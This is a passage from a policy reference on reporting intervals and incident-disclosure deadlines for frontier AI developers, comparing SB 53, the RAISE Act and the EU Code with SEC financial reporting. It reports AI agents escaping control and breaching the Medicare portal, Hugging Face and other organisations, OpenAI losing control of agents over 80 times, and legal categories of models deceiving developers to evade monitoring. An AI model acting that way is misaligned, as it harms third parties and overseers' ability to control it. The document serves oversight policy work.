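| Share of the model's work that people review | Gradually, or at once if the company changes its rules | Quarterly, plus a trigger for a large fall |

Research automation is the most difficult item to assign to either periodic or milestone-triggered reports. A company may hand over work to its models one task at a time, in which case a quarterly series would show the trend far better than a single week's figure. But the reported productivity gain from Mythos Preview suggests that one new model can change the pace of research in a few weeks. ARI's combination of quarterly figures and a four-day notice suits both cases, provided that the law defines a material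 change. It could, for example, require a notice when the share of computing power used for autonomous research has risen by ten percentage points since the last report.

The regulator may not need to hear about every sudden change immediately. The next quarterly report is probably soon enough if a company gives ten more employees access to a model it has already reported, but three months is much too long if the company gives the model control over the system that monitors it. Incidents during internal use need their own, shorter deadlines.

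### The confidentiality objection

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A report on how a company uses its models could help competitors copy its methods or reveal that it has started a new training run. Charnock and colleagues also worry that if a company publicly disclosed a large shift of computing power to automated research, its rivals might speed up their own.

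Security is a stronger objection to publication, because a list of safeguards against dishonest employees would help such employees evade them. Delaney and colleagues therefore want developers to put this information in a separate confidential annex. They also suggest considering what information a misbehaving AI system might gain if it got access to a report.

These concerns mostly affect who should read a report, less so when it should be due. A developer can send the full version to the regulator first and publish a redacted summary later. Charnock and colleagues suggest such a delay for information about how an internal model is related to public ones. ARI would keep the filings confidential, exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests, and require public summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would also publish combined figures each year, but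 with only a handful of companies included, rivals might be able to guess some individual numbers.

Confidential filing still leaves some risk. A regulator holding detailed reports from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies, so it shouldn't ask for technical details it doesn't need. A company may also fear how the regulator itself will react to a bad report, which confidentiality can't prevent. To address this, ARI would penalise knowingly false statements but never penalise a company solely for a truthful disclosure. A company could still face penalties if the disclosure revealed that it had broken another rule, so it might remain reluctant to look for problems.

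Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because independent researchers can't compare a report with other evidence. Someone outside the company therefore needs enough access to check the report. Charnock and colleagues give two examples of such access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. SB 53 doesn't require such access for its quarterly summaries.

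## How soon must incidents between reports be disclosed?

An incident can happen the day after a developer files its quarterly report, so legislators set separate deadlines for incidents. Current deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, and all of them start when the developer learns of the incident, which can be weeks after it happens. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website. The company took between 43 and 54 days to notice, and at least another 29 days to tell the government.

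The table shows the deadlines as of December 2026. The American entries come from the California Legislature's text of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting section of the RAISE Act. The European entries come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

| Rule | Incident | Deadline | When the period starts |
|---|---|---|---|
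| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| SB 53 | One that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk |
| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that the incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it has |
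| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | One that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | As above |
| EU Code | Other serious harm, such as to health or property | 15 days | As above |

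Developers send Californian incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and European ones to the AI Office. New York's go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In California and New York, disclosures due within 24 hours go to an authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police.

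The Code's deadlines apply to the first report. After that, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days of its resolution. If a signatory files its first report on August 17 and resolves the incident on October 1, it owes an update by September 14 and the final report by November 30. In California and New York, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it but doesn't have to.

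Article 73 of the AI Act sets another set of incident deadlines, for high-risk AI systems such as hiring software. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives them as 2, 10 and 15 days. The duty to report serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models is in Article 55, as the law firm Freshfields points out.

### Who has to know, and how much?

All these rules refer to what the developer knows, but none of the wording in the table specifies who in the company has to know it. Suppose an automated monitor flags an agent's behaviour on March 1, 2027, an engineer reads the alert on March 4, and the security team confirms a critical safety incident on March 18. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on March 18, so its report isn't due until April 2. Under the RAISE Act, the engineer probably had enough facts on March 4 for a reasonable belief that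 an incident had occurred, so the report would be due on March 7.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists this "reasonable belief" standard among the main differences between the two laws. The standard may matter more than the gap between 15 days and 72 hours, because it limits how long a company can spend confirming an incident before the countdown starts. Legislators could go further and treat anything known to the staff who monitor models as known to the developer.

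Companies want time to confirm an incident before they disclose it. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company contacts an affected organisation once it is "confident" it has identified an incident. He declined to commit to a number of days and said governments should set their own deadlines, since some want a deep analysis and others want to know immediately. A short first report followed by updates would satisfy both groups. SB 53 requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Of these, only the reasons are likely to take a developer long to work out.

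### Which events count?

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

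The first three kinds of critical safety incident require that someone has already been harmed. Because the 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, this requirement makes the rule less useful than it looks. A developer that lost control of a model and expected it to injure someone tomorrow might have no incident to report today, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) is almost identical. The RAISE Act's definition was broader when legislators first passed it. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request and the critical failure of technical controls, if either event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An agent that left its test environment might have met that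 definition without injuring anyone.

### The breaches of 2026

The agent in the Australian case reached non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released in parliament, dates the breach to early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

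SB 53 was in force, but on the public facts the breach doesn't fit any of its four categories of incident. New York's law wasn't yet in force. Even in 2027 it might not cover a similar case, because it applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The EU's position is less clear because the model was internal, and lawyers haven't settled whether the AI Act covers internal models. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, though the government may introduce one in 2027. A government taskforce is considering whether the breach was a crime, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

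The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, became public much faster. Hugging Face's investigators traced the agents' activity to July 9–13, and the company disclosed the intrusion on July 16, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. On July 20, four days after that disclosure, OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.

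Californian officials said this breach didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold either (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). If the Code's five-day limit had applied from July 20, the first report would have been due on July 25. But the Commission couldn't enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

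California sued OpenAI on November 16 over this and other incidents, alleging public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim depends on SB 53. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during tests, the earliest in April, according to a July report by Anadolu Agency. The disclosure therefore came 91 to 120 days after the first breach. That time can't be divided between discovery and reporting without knowing when Anthropic first noticed each breach. SB 53 probably didn't require a report because, as in the OpenAI cases, the known harm was unauthorised access, with no reported deaths or injuries.

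### What a shorter deadline would have changed

In the Medicare case, OpenAI learned of the breach in August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and no later than August 12. It therefore took OpenAI between 43 and 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to 40 days to report it. OpenAI attributed the reporting delay to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro reported.

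The next table shows when Australia would have heard if each deadline had applied and OpenAI had discovered the breach on August 12.

| Deadline after discovery | Latest date for the report | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| None, as happened | September 10 | 83 |
| 15 days, as in SB 53 | August 27 | 69 |
| 5 days, as in the Code for cybersecurity breaches | August 17 | 59 |
| 72 hours, as in the RAISE Act | August 15 | 57 |
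| 24 hours | August 13 | 55 |

Any of these deadlines would have helped, but a 24-hour deadline saves only two weeks compared with a 15-day one. The other 54 days are the delay before discovery, which no reporting deadline can reduce.

After OpenAI sent its email, almost 36 more hours passed before staff at Services Australia saw it. The company had written to an address that the agency uses for security tips from the public. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about it on September 19. A law can shorten this delay by naming a recipient who is on duty at all hours.

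Existing American laws would not have solved this problem, because they require developers to report to a state office but not to tell the victim. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to state and federal bodies, but SB 53's reporting section, as published by Counsel Stack, doesn't mention foreign governments or private companies. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", a term broad enough to include Australia but not Hugging Face.

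### Would a quarterly search of the logs have helped?

To reduce discovery delay, a rule has to make developers look for incidents. It could require them to search their logs every quarter for unauthorised activity during training, testing and internal use, and to report the result even if they found nothing. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, but developers can write them without doing such a search.

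Suppose each search covered one calendar quarter and the results were due 15 days after the quarter ended. OpenAI would have had to search its April to June logs by July 15, 26 days after the Medicare breach and at least 17 days before it learned of the breach. Anthropic would have had to find any breaches from April by the same date, about two weeks before its disclosure. But the Hugging Face breach happened in the next quarter, so the results would not have been due until October 15, three months after the victim announced it.

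The Medicare result is partly luck, because the breach happened near the end of a quarter. An incident on July 1 could have stayed undiscovered for 106 days, until October 15. If incidents were spread evenly over the quarter, the average delay would be about 60 days, slightly longer than OpenAI took. With monthly searches on the same terms, the longest delay would be about 45 days. A quarterly search therefore mainly helps by limiting the longest delays, which matters most for incidents that neither the victim nor the developer would otherwise notice.

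Even the 26-day figure assumes that OpenAI would have recognised the breach in its logs. It found the incident during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack, when it knew what kind of behaviour to look for. According to Information Age, the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Lehane put the data at 50 petabytes and said that AI flagged material for people to examine. A review of a single quarter would cover less data, but a company could still do a superficial search and truthfully report that it had found nothing. The rule would need to specify the kinds of activity to look for and require the developer to describe how it searched.

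Developers would also have to keep logs. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission wants providers to track and document relevant information continuously, because early signs of a serious incident are often scattered and easily lost or overwritten by the time a provider learns of it.

A quarterly search would also produce a regular count of incidents. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK reports that the company had disclosed 27 such incidents when the state sued. No court has tested these allegations. Some of the incidents may have been minor, but a regulator that received these counts every quarter could have asked about them months earlier.

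Monitoring models while they run could shorten the delay before discovery much further. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected another agent's escape on September 20 within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before people intervened. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company has asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring during training and evaluation. OpenAI's suggested wording covers only conduct that could both get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. If either were enough, the duty would also cover a model that breaks in without reaching anything confidential.

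## How often should reports fall due, given what they cost?

Every additional report takes time to write and read. The US Commerce Department estimated that its proposed quarterly reports would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, according to the Federal Register. If the rule had covered 15 companies, the department's highest estimate, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter, roughly two weeks' work for one person. With five companies, each would have spent 1,000 hours a year.

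If an hour of this work costs $150, 333 hours cost about $50,000, or 0.01% of annual revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold. Even ten times the official figure would be only 0.1%. Expense alone is therefore a weak argument against quarterly reports. A better argument is that the work would fall on the few people who understand the training runs and safety tests, and who may be needed to run those tests.

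Quarterly reports probably wouldn't all take the same number of hours. Companies that had answered the department's survey in January 2024 would have had to report only what had changed since then. Suppose a full account of a company's plans, tests and security takes 200 hours, and each of three updates takes 44. Moving from quarterly to annual reports would cut the number of reports by 75% but the year's work by only about 40%.

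*SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, lists costs to state bodies but not to developers. It quotes the bill's supporters, including its co-sponsor the Secure AI Project, who called the requirements on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

The supporters had a reason to play down the burden, but Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an advisory report that Governor Newsom requested in September 2024. They observe that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, so sharing it costs them considerably less. This is convincing for test results and security policies, but less so for an overall judgement about catastrophic risk, which a company's lawyers will want to review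 before it goes to a regulator. The argument also doesn't show how often reports should fall due. A developer that publishes a system card with each release has done the work at release, which may not be near the end of a quarter.

According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, fees on developers fund the office that enforces New York's RAISE Act, so developers will pay for both writing the reports and having them read. They will also have less choice of dates than the Act's wording suggests, because current guidance from the Department of Financial Services sets quarterly deadlines for internal-use summaries, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

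The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* points out that large developers will have overlapping duties in California, New York and Illinois from January 2027. A company whose Californian and New York summaries fall due in different months would have to update much the same assessment eight times a year. Developers can avoid this by matching New York's dates, since California's SB 53 lets them set their own reasonable schedule. Bommasani and colleagues warn that fragmented incident-reporting systems can cause "reporting fatigue" among the people who file, and recommend consolidating them. The same reasoning applies to periodic reports, because a common form and date would save work without making any regulator wait longer.

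### Who will read the reports?

Governor Newsom's proposed budget for 2026–27 includes two positions and $618,000 a year for California's Office of Emergency Services to set up channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries. The Department of Justice would get eight positions and $2.2 million to implement SB 53, then $2.1 million a year. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for March 5 gives these figures. The committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for May 28 recommended approving both requests, as did the California Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan*, though neither document is the final budget. The fiscal analysis of SB 53 left out the Office's costs because of late amendments to the bill.

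If 15 developers sent quarterly summaries, two people working 1,800 hours a year each could spend up to 60 hours on each of the year's 60 summaries, assuming they did nothing else. That is plenty of time to read a short document and ask questions about it.

Monthly summaries could overwhelm the same staff. If each summary took 30 hours to review, whatever the interval, 60 quarterly summaries a year would take 1,800 hours, half the available time, but 180 monthly summaries would take 5,400 hours. After one year, the staff would have a backlog of 1,800 hours, and a new summary would wait six months before anyone read it. The state would then learn about events later than with quarterly summaries. Shorter monthly summaries would reduce the problem, but the staff would still have to check each one against the last.

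Expertise may be harder to find than staff time. In its cost estimate for SB 53, the Department of Justice expected to need attorneys, analysts, IT specialists, legal secretaries and outside consultants. It makes sense to hire these people to investigate violations, but most of them couldn't judge whether a developer had tested a model properly.

New York's office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, a few months before the law takes effect, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. More hires were due to follow, and Department of Financial Services staff with expertise in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law. The office will also get help from a new Binghamton University research centre, which has $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review developers' safety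 frameworks, The Paypers reports.

Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, will spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory incident reports, though they think the benefits probably far exceed that cost. A regulator of frontier AI would hear from far fewer companies, so its workload would depend mainly on how often each one reports and how much it sends. Bommasani and colleagues warn that overly broad criteria can make important reports hard to find among unimportant ones, and recommend starting with a narrow set of reportable events and revising it as reports come in.

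### A model of the best interval

The simple model below is this reference's own. It has the same form as a formula that businesses use to decide how often to restock a warehouse. It weighs the cost of reports against the cost of learning about events late, using four quantities:

- λ is the number of reportable events at a developer each year.
- h is the cost of learning about one event a year late.
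- F is the cost of one periodic report, including the time to write and read it.
- T is the interval between periodic reports, in years.

A developer files 1/T reports a year, at a cost of F/T. If events are equally likely at any time, each waits half an interval on average before the regulator hears of it, so the delays cost hλT/2 a year. Adding the two gives:

Yearly cost = F/T + hλT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when a small change in T makes no difference to it, that is, when F/T² = hλ/2. This gives:

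Best interval: T = √(2F/(hλ))

Lowest yearly cost: √(2Fhλ)

Milestone-triggered reports cost c each, or λc a year. They have no delay cost in this model if both kinds of report have the same filing lag, because the lag then adds the same amount to each side of the comparison. Milestone reports are therefore cheaper when λc is less than √(2Fhλ), which is the same as:

λ < 2Fh/c²

Suppose a report of either kind costs 1 unit (F = c = 1), a month's delay for one event also costs 1 unit (h = 12), and there are four events a year. The best interval is then √(2/48), or 0.204 years, about 2.4 months. The table compares this with other intervals.

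| Reporting rule | Cost of reports | Cost of delay | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Every 2.4 months | 4.9 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Every 3 months | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Every 6 months | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Every year | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| At each milestone | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Quarterly reports cost only 2% more than reports at the best interval, so a regulator has little to gain from fine-tuning the interval. Milestone reports cost less than half as much as reports under any periodic rule, and they stay cheaper up to 24 events a year. Bommasani and colleagues point out that incident reports cost companies something only when an incident happens.

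The value of h is a guess, but because the best interval depends on its square root, an error in h changes the interval proportionally less. If delay costs four times as much as assumed, the best interval halves to 1.2 months. If reports cost four times as much, it doubles to 4.9 months. Six-monthly reports would be best in this example only if one report cost as much as six months' delay for one event, and annual reports only if it cost as much as two years' delay.

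The example seems to undervalue early warning when its costs are converted to dollars. If a report costs $12,500 (83 hours of work at $150 an hour), then a month's delay also costs only $12,500. If the regulator valued learning about a dangerous model a month sooner at $1 million, the best periodic interval would be about eight days, and the yearly cost would be $1.1 million, compared with $50,000 for milestone reports. No regulator would want to read a full report every eight days, so milestone reports suit very urgent events better than a shorter interval does.

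Periodic reports cost less, however, when changes are frequent and minor. Suppose a developer updates a model every week and h is only 1, because nobody needs to know about any one update quickly. Reporting every update would cost 52 units a year, while the best periodic rule, again with an interval of about 2.4 months, would cost 10.2.

Milestone reports also lose much of their advantage if they take longer to prepare. If the law allows a month more for a milestone report than for a periodic one, each event adds another unit of delay, and milestone reports keep their advantage only up to six events a year instead of 24. A report that costs twice as much to write has the same effect. A short notice on the day of the event would avoid most of the added delay and expense.

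### Where the model breaks down

The cost model depends on everyone agreeing on what counts as an event. In practice, a developer often has to decide whether a model is "substantially" different or a change is "significant", and may decide that it isn't. Suppose the regulator learns about an unreported event a year late, while periodic reports would have revealed it because they describe every model in internal use. In the example, milestone-triggered reports stop being cheaper than periodic ones once the developer leaves out about 13% of its events, or roughly one every two years. That rate isn't extreme, since Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting, such as for adverse reactions to vaccines.

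Developers can also influence when an event happens, for example by postponing a test or a release, but the model assumes that events arrive at random. If deadlines ran from announcements, and every announcement came six weeks after the event, as with Claude Mythos Preview, milestone reports would cost 9.5 units a year in the example. That is almost as much as the best periodic rule, and developers can't move the dates of periodic reports.

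The model also assumes that every event is equally urgent. Suppose three of the four events each year have an h of 2 and the other has an h of 42. The average is still 12, so the recommended interval is still 2.4 months, which is too long for the urgent event and shorter than the others need. If the developer reported the urgent event at once, it could report the other three every seven months or so, and the total cost would fall from 9.8 to 4.5. However, the regulator has to know in advance which events are urgent, and a change that looked minor could turn out to be dangerous.

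The harm from delay may not grow at a steady rate either. If a regulator wants to influence a release planned for six weeks after internal use begins, a report is useful for that purpose only if it arrives within those six weeks. With quarterly reports due on the last day of the quarter, the regulator would receive the report in time in about 46% of cases. If the company had another 15 days to file, that would fall to about 30%.

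In the model, a periodic report is also worthless if nothing has happened. With four randomly timed events a year, 37% of quarters would have none. A nil report for those quarters costs little. If it costs a tenth as much as a full report, the yearly cost of the quarterly rule falls from 10 units to 8.7.

That is still more than twice the cost of milestone reports, so nil reports must be useful enough to justify the difference. They probably are, because they let the regulator distinguish a quiet quarter from a missed report. Periodic reports also provide figures the regulator can compare over time, such as the share of computing power used for automated research. The model does not include any of these benefits.

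### How fast does the frontier move?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks models on a capabilities index that combines results from many tests. From February 2024 to June 2026, models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. A quarter is 13 weeks, so the most capable model at the end of one quarter had often lost its lead by the end of the next.

If a model leads for exactly seven weeks, starting on a random date, it has a 46% chance of gaining and losing the lead between two quarterly reporting dates. With six-monthly reports, the chance is 73%. With monthly reports, at least one date always falls within the seven weeks. Quarterly reports would miss a larger share of leads shorter than the median.

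However, a new leader isn't necessarily a reportable event. It may be only slightly better than the last one, and its release may already be public. The index also compares models across the industry, whereas λ counts events at one developer. If the lead changed every seven weeks, it would change about seven times a year, or roughly twice per company if divided among four leading companies. That is far below the 24 events a year at which milestone reports stop being cheaper in the example. Each company would also have events that the index doesn't capture, such as putting an unreleased model into internal use.

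If faster development doubles the number of events at each developer to eight a year, the best periodic interval shortens from 2.4 months to 1.7. If each event also becomes twice as urgent, because the regulator has half as long to respond, the interval shortens to 1.2 months and the yearly cost of periodic reports doubles to 19.6, compared with 8 for milestone reports.

If development speeds up, a regulator should improve its milestones before asking for monthly reports, but it would need more staff either way. If fifteen developers each reached eight milestones a year, they would send 120 reports. Reviewing these at 30 hours each would take all the working time of the two people California's proposed budget would fund.

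## What do deadlines in other regulated industries show?

Nobody has measured how reporting deadlines affect frontier AI developers, because the rules are too new. In three older fields (company accounts, nuclear safeguards and drug trials), regulators have used both fixed-date and event-based deadlines for decades. Each field differs from AI in ways that limit the comparison.

| Field | Main readers | Who reports | How fast things change | Can outsiders see the events? |
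|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company accounts | Investors | Thousands of companies | Weeks to quarters | Often, through customers, courts and analysts |
| Nuclear safeguards | An international agency | Governments | Years, for a new plant | Partly, from satellites |
| Drug trials | The regulator and the doctors running the trial | Drug companies and other sponsors | Days for one reaction, months for a pattern | Doctors and patients see the reactions |
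| Frontier AI | Mostly government agencies | Perhaps 5 to 15 companies | Weeks | Rarely, before release |

### Company accounts

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to file a report after each of the first three quarters of the year and an annual report after the fourth. They must also file a Form 8-K within four business days of certain events, such as entering bankruptcy, completing an acquisition or signing a major agreement with a customer.

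Suppose a company signs a major agreement on Friday, January 2. The 8-K is due the following Thursday. Without an 8-K, investors might first read about the agreement in the quarterly report, which a large company files within 40 days of the quarter's end. That would be around May 10, 18 weeks after the signing.

The event deadline used to be much longer. According to *The 8-K Trading Gap*, a 2015 working paper by Cohen, Jackson and Mitts, the SEC created Form 8-K in 1936 and gave companies until ten days after the end of the month in which an event happened, so some had about 40 days. In 1977 it cut the limit to five business days. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress told companies to disclose material changes urgently, and the SEC proposed a limit of two business days. Law firms and investment banks objected, and in 2004 the SEC settled on four business days.

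Most events on the 8-K list leave a record with someone other than the company. A court has the bankruptcy filing, and the customer has a copy of the contract. An AI developer that starts using a much more capable model internally may leave no such record. Legislators could list specific events, as the 8-K does, but they would have to choose events that leave evidence, such as a large chip rental, or require developers to keep logs.

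### Did compulsory reports make information timelier?

The SEC required annual reports from 1934, half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly reports from 1970. Many companies reported quarterly before the SEC required it, because the New York Stock Exchange had been pressing for quarterly reports since the 1920s. By the mid-1950s, 90% of the active domestic companies on that exchange published quarterly earnings. The American Stock Exchange resisted quarterly reporting until 1962, fearing that companies would leave rather than comply.

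Butler, Kraft and Weiss (2007), in *The effect of reporting frequency on the timeliness of earnings*, used this mixture to test whether more frequent reports get information to investors sooner. They collected 28,824 yearly records of how often companies reported between 1950 and 1973. They scored each company on how early in the year its share price reflected that year's earnings, with a higher score meaning that investors learned sooner.

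From 1951 to 1969, companies that reported quarterly scored 6.21 and those that reported half-yearly scored 5.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Quarterly reporters had a clear advantage only in the years up to 1955.

Butler and colleagues also followed 180 companies that switched from half-yearly to quarterly reports. They treated the 98 that switched before 1967 as volunteers. The other 82 switched in 1967 or later, when the SEC was preparing or enforcing its requirement.

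| Companies | Score before the switch | Score after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 volunteers | 5.36 | 6.38 | At the 10% level |
| 82 under compulsion | 6.35 | 6.87 | No |

They conclude that there is little evidence that forcing companies to report more often makes earnings information timelier. However, the scores of the companies that were forced to did rise, by about half as much as the volunteers' scores, and an effect of that size could easily go undetected in a sample of 82 companies. These companies also started at almost the level the volunteers reached, so they may have had less to gain. The two groups mostly switched in different years, which makes their scores hard to compare directly.

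One explanation suggested in the study is that investors may have already learned most of what the extra reports contained from financial analysts and other sources. A regulator trying to learn about an unreleased AI model has far fewer other sources, because no analyst follows the model and customers haven't used it. A compulsory report should therefore add more to what the regulator knows than a third or fourth earnings report adds to what investors know.

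The study also cites research by Bushee and Leuz on the OTC Bulletin Board, a lightly regulated market for small stocks. When the SEC extended its reporting rules to that market in 1999 and 2000, about 76% of the companies traded there left it. A company training a frontier model can't avoid the law so easily, but one near a reporting threshold could keep its next model just below that threshold.

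In 1945, at the end of the Second World War, the SEC required quarterly reports only from companies that earned more than 25% of their sales from war contracts, because investors might not expect those sales to fall. An AI regulator could similarly ask for more frequent reports from a developer whose situation is changing quickly, such as one that has just handed much of its research over to models, and leave the others on a slower schedule.

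### Did frequent reports change what companies did?

A reporting schedule can affect the activity being reported. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) studied whether companies invested less after they began reporting more often.

They identified 545 cases between 1950 and 1970 in which the SEC or the American Stock Exchange had pushed a company to report more often. They matched each company with one of similar size in the same broad industry that was already reporting quarterly. They compared how investment changed in each pair, using up to five years of data on either side of the switch. A recession that cut investment everywhere would affect both companies, so it would not distort the comparison.

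In the 2017 manuscript of the article, yearly investment in fixed assets such as factories and machinery fell relative to the matched companies by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets. For a company with $100 million in assets, that is $1.5 million to $1.9 million a year. The decline lasted at least five years.

Kraft and colleagues attribute much of the fall in investment to short-sighted management. A new factory can depress profits for several quarters before it earns anything, and investors who see only the poor profits may sell the shares, so a manager who worries about the share price might not build it. The fall was concentrated in industries where new equipment takes a long time to pay off, and there was no similar fall in short-term assets such as inventories. If the companies had only stopped wasting money because investors were watching them more closely, they should have produced as much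 as before with fewer assets, but their productivity and sales growth declined.

Other studies of frequent reporting are more favourable. Fu and colleagues studied the same period in the US and found that frequent reporting made capital cheaper for companies. *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, by Nallareddy and colleagues, found no fall in investment among British companies that had to start publishing quarterly statements. Kraft and colleagues think the content of the reports explains the difference, because 94% of the British companies published descriptions without quarterly sales or earnings figures.

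The share-price mechanism doesn't apply to a confidential report that only a regulator reads, but it could apply to public safety figures. Suppose a developer publishes its score on a misalignment test every quarter. A year-long project to make models easier to monitor wouldn't raise the score until it was finished, while training the model to do better on that test might raise it within weeks. If customers and journalists watched the score, managers would have a reason to prefer the training. The British evidence suggests that written explanations carry less of this risk than headline numbers, but they are harder to compare from one quarter to the next. A regulator that wants comparable figures could collect them confidentially.

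### What happens before the report arrives?

Cohen and colleagues studied the four business days that companies have to file an 8-K after a reportable event. During that time, the company's directors and officers know about the event but most investors don't. US law also requires these insiders to disclose their own trades, so the researchers could match trades to events. They found 15,419 8-Ks with at least one insider trade between the event and the filing.

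On average, the insiders' trades earned 0.42% more than expected from the market, or $420 on a trade of $100,000. Their open-market purchases, which are fairly rare, earned an extra 1.63%. To check whether these gains came from general knowledge of the company, the researchers tested a rule of buying on the day a company signs a major agreement with a customer or supplier and selling just before it discloses the agreement. The rule would have earned about 0.35% per agreement, so knowing about the agreement was valuable in itself.

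The study doesn't show that these trades were illegal or that the four-day limit caused the profits. Insiders may have traded because a filing was coming, or they may have delayed the filing so they could trade. News of some events may also have reached the public before the 8-K.

The important lesson for AI is that people inside a company can use the time before a report is due. At an AI developer, the most worrying possibility is probably that staff will use the model itself, giving it more permissions or letting it train a successor before the regulator knows it exists.

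Shortening the deadline is one response, but Cohen and colleagues point out that if a company must disclose an agreement as soon as a manager signs it, a manager who wants time to trade can postpone signing. Similarly, an AI developer that had to report on the first day of "extensive" internal use could describe the first month as a trial.

Another response is to restrict what people may do until the report is filed. A bill in Congress, described by the National Law Review, would have required companies to adopt policies reasonably designed to prevent insiders from trading before then. A similar AI rule could let a developer start testing a new model at once but forbid it to extend the model's access to important systems until it had filed a short notice. The deadline would then matter less, because a developer in a hurry would have a reason to file quickly.

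### The proposal to report twice a year

On May 5, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed letting public companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones. Companies would still file an annual report. They would choose their schedule once a year by ticking a box on the cover of that report, according to Orrick's *SEC proposes elective semiannual reporting option for public companies* (2026). RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026) says the half-yearly report would be due 40 or 45 days after the period ends, depending on the company's status. Under this proposal, if the agreement of January 2 didn't require an 8-K, investors in a large company that chose the new schedule might not read about it until around August 9, 31 weeks later.

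Investor groups oppose the change. In July, the CFA Institute, the Investment Adviser Association and the CFP Board warned that it would widen information gaps and raise costs for financial advisers and their clients (Almazora, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, 2026). In November, a group of Wharton professors argued that the proposal overstates the benefits of half-yearly reports and understates the harms (Knowledge at Wharton, *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*, 2026).

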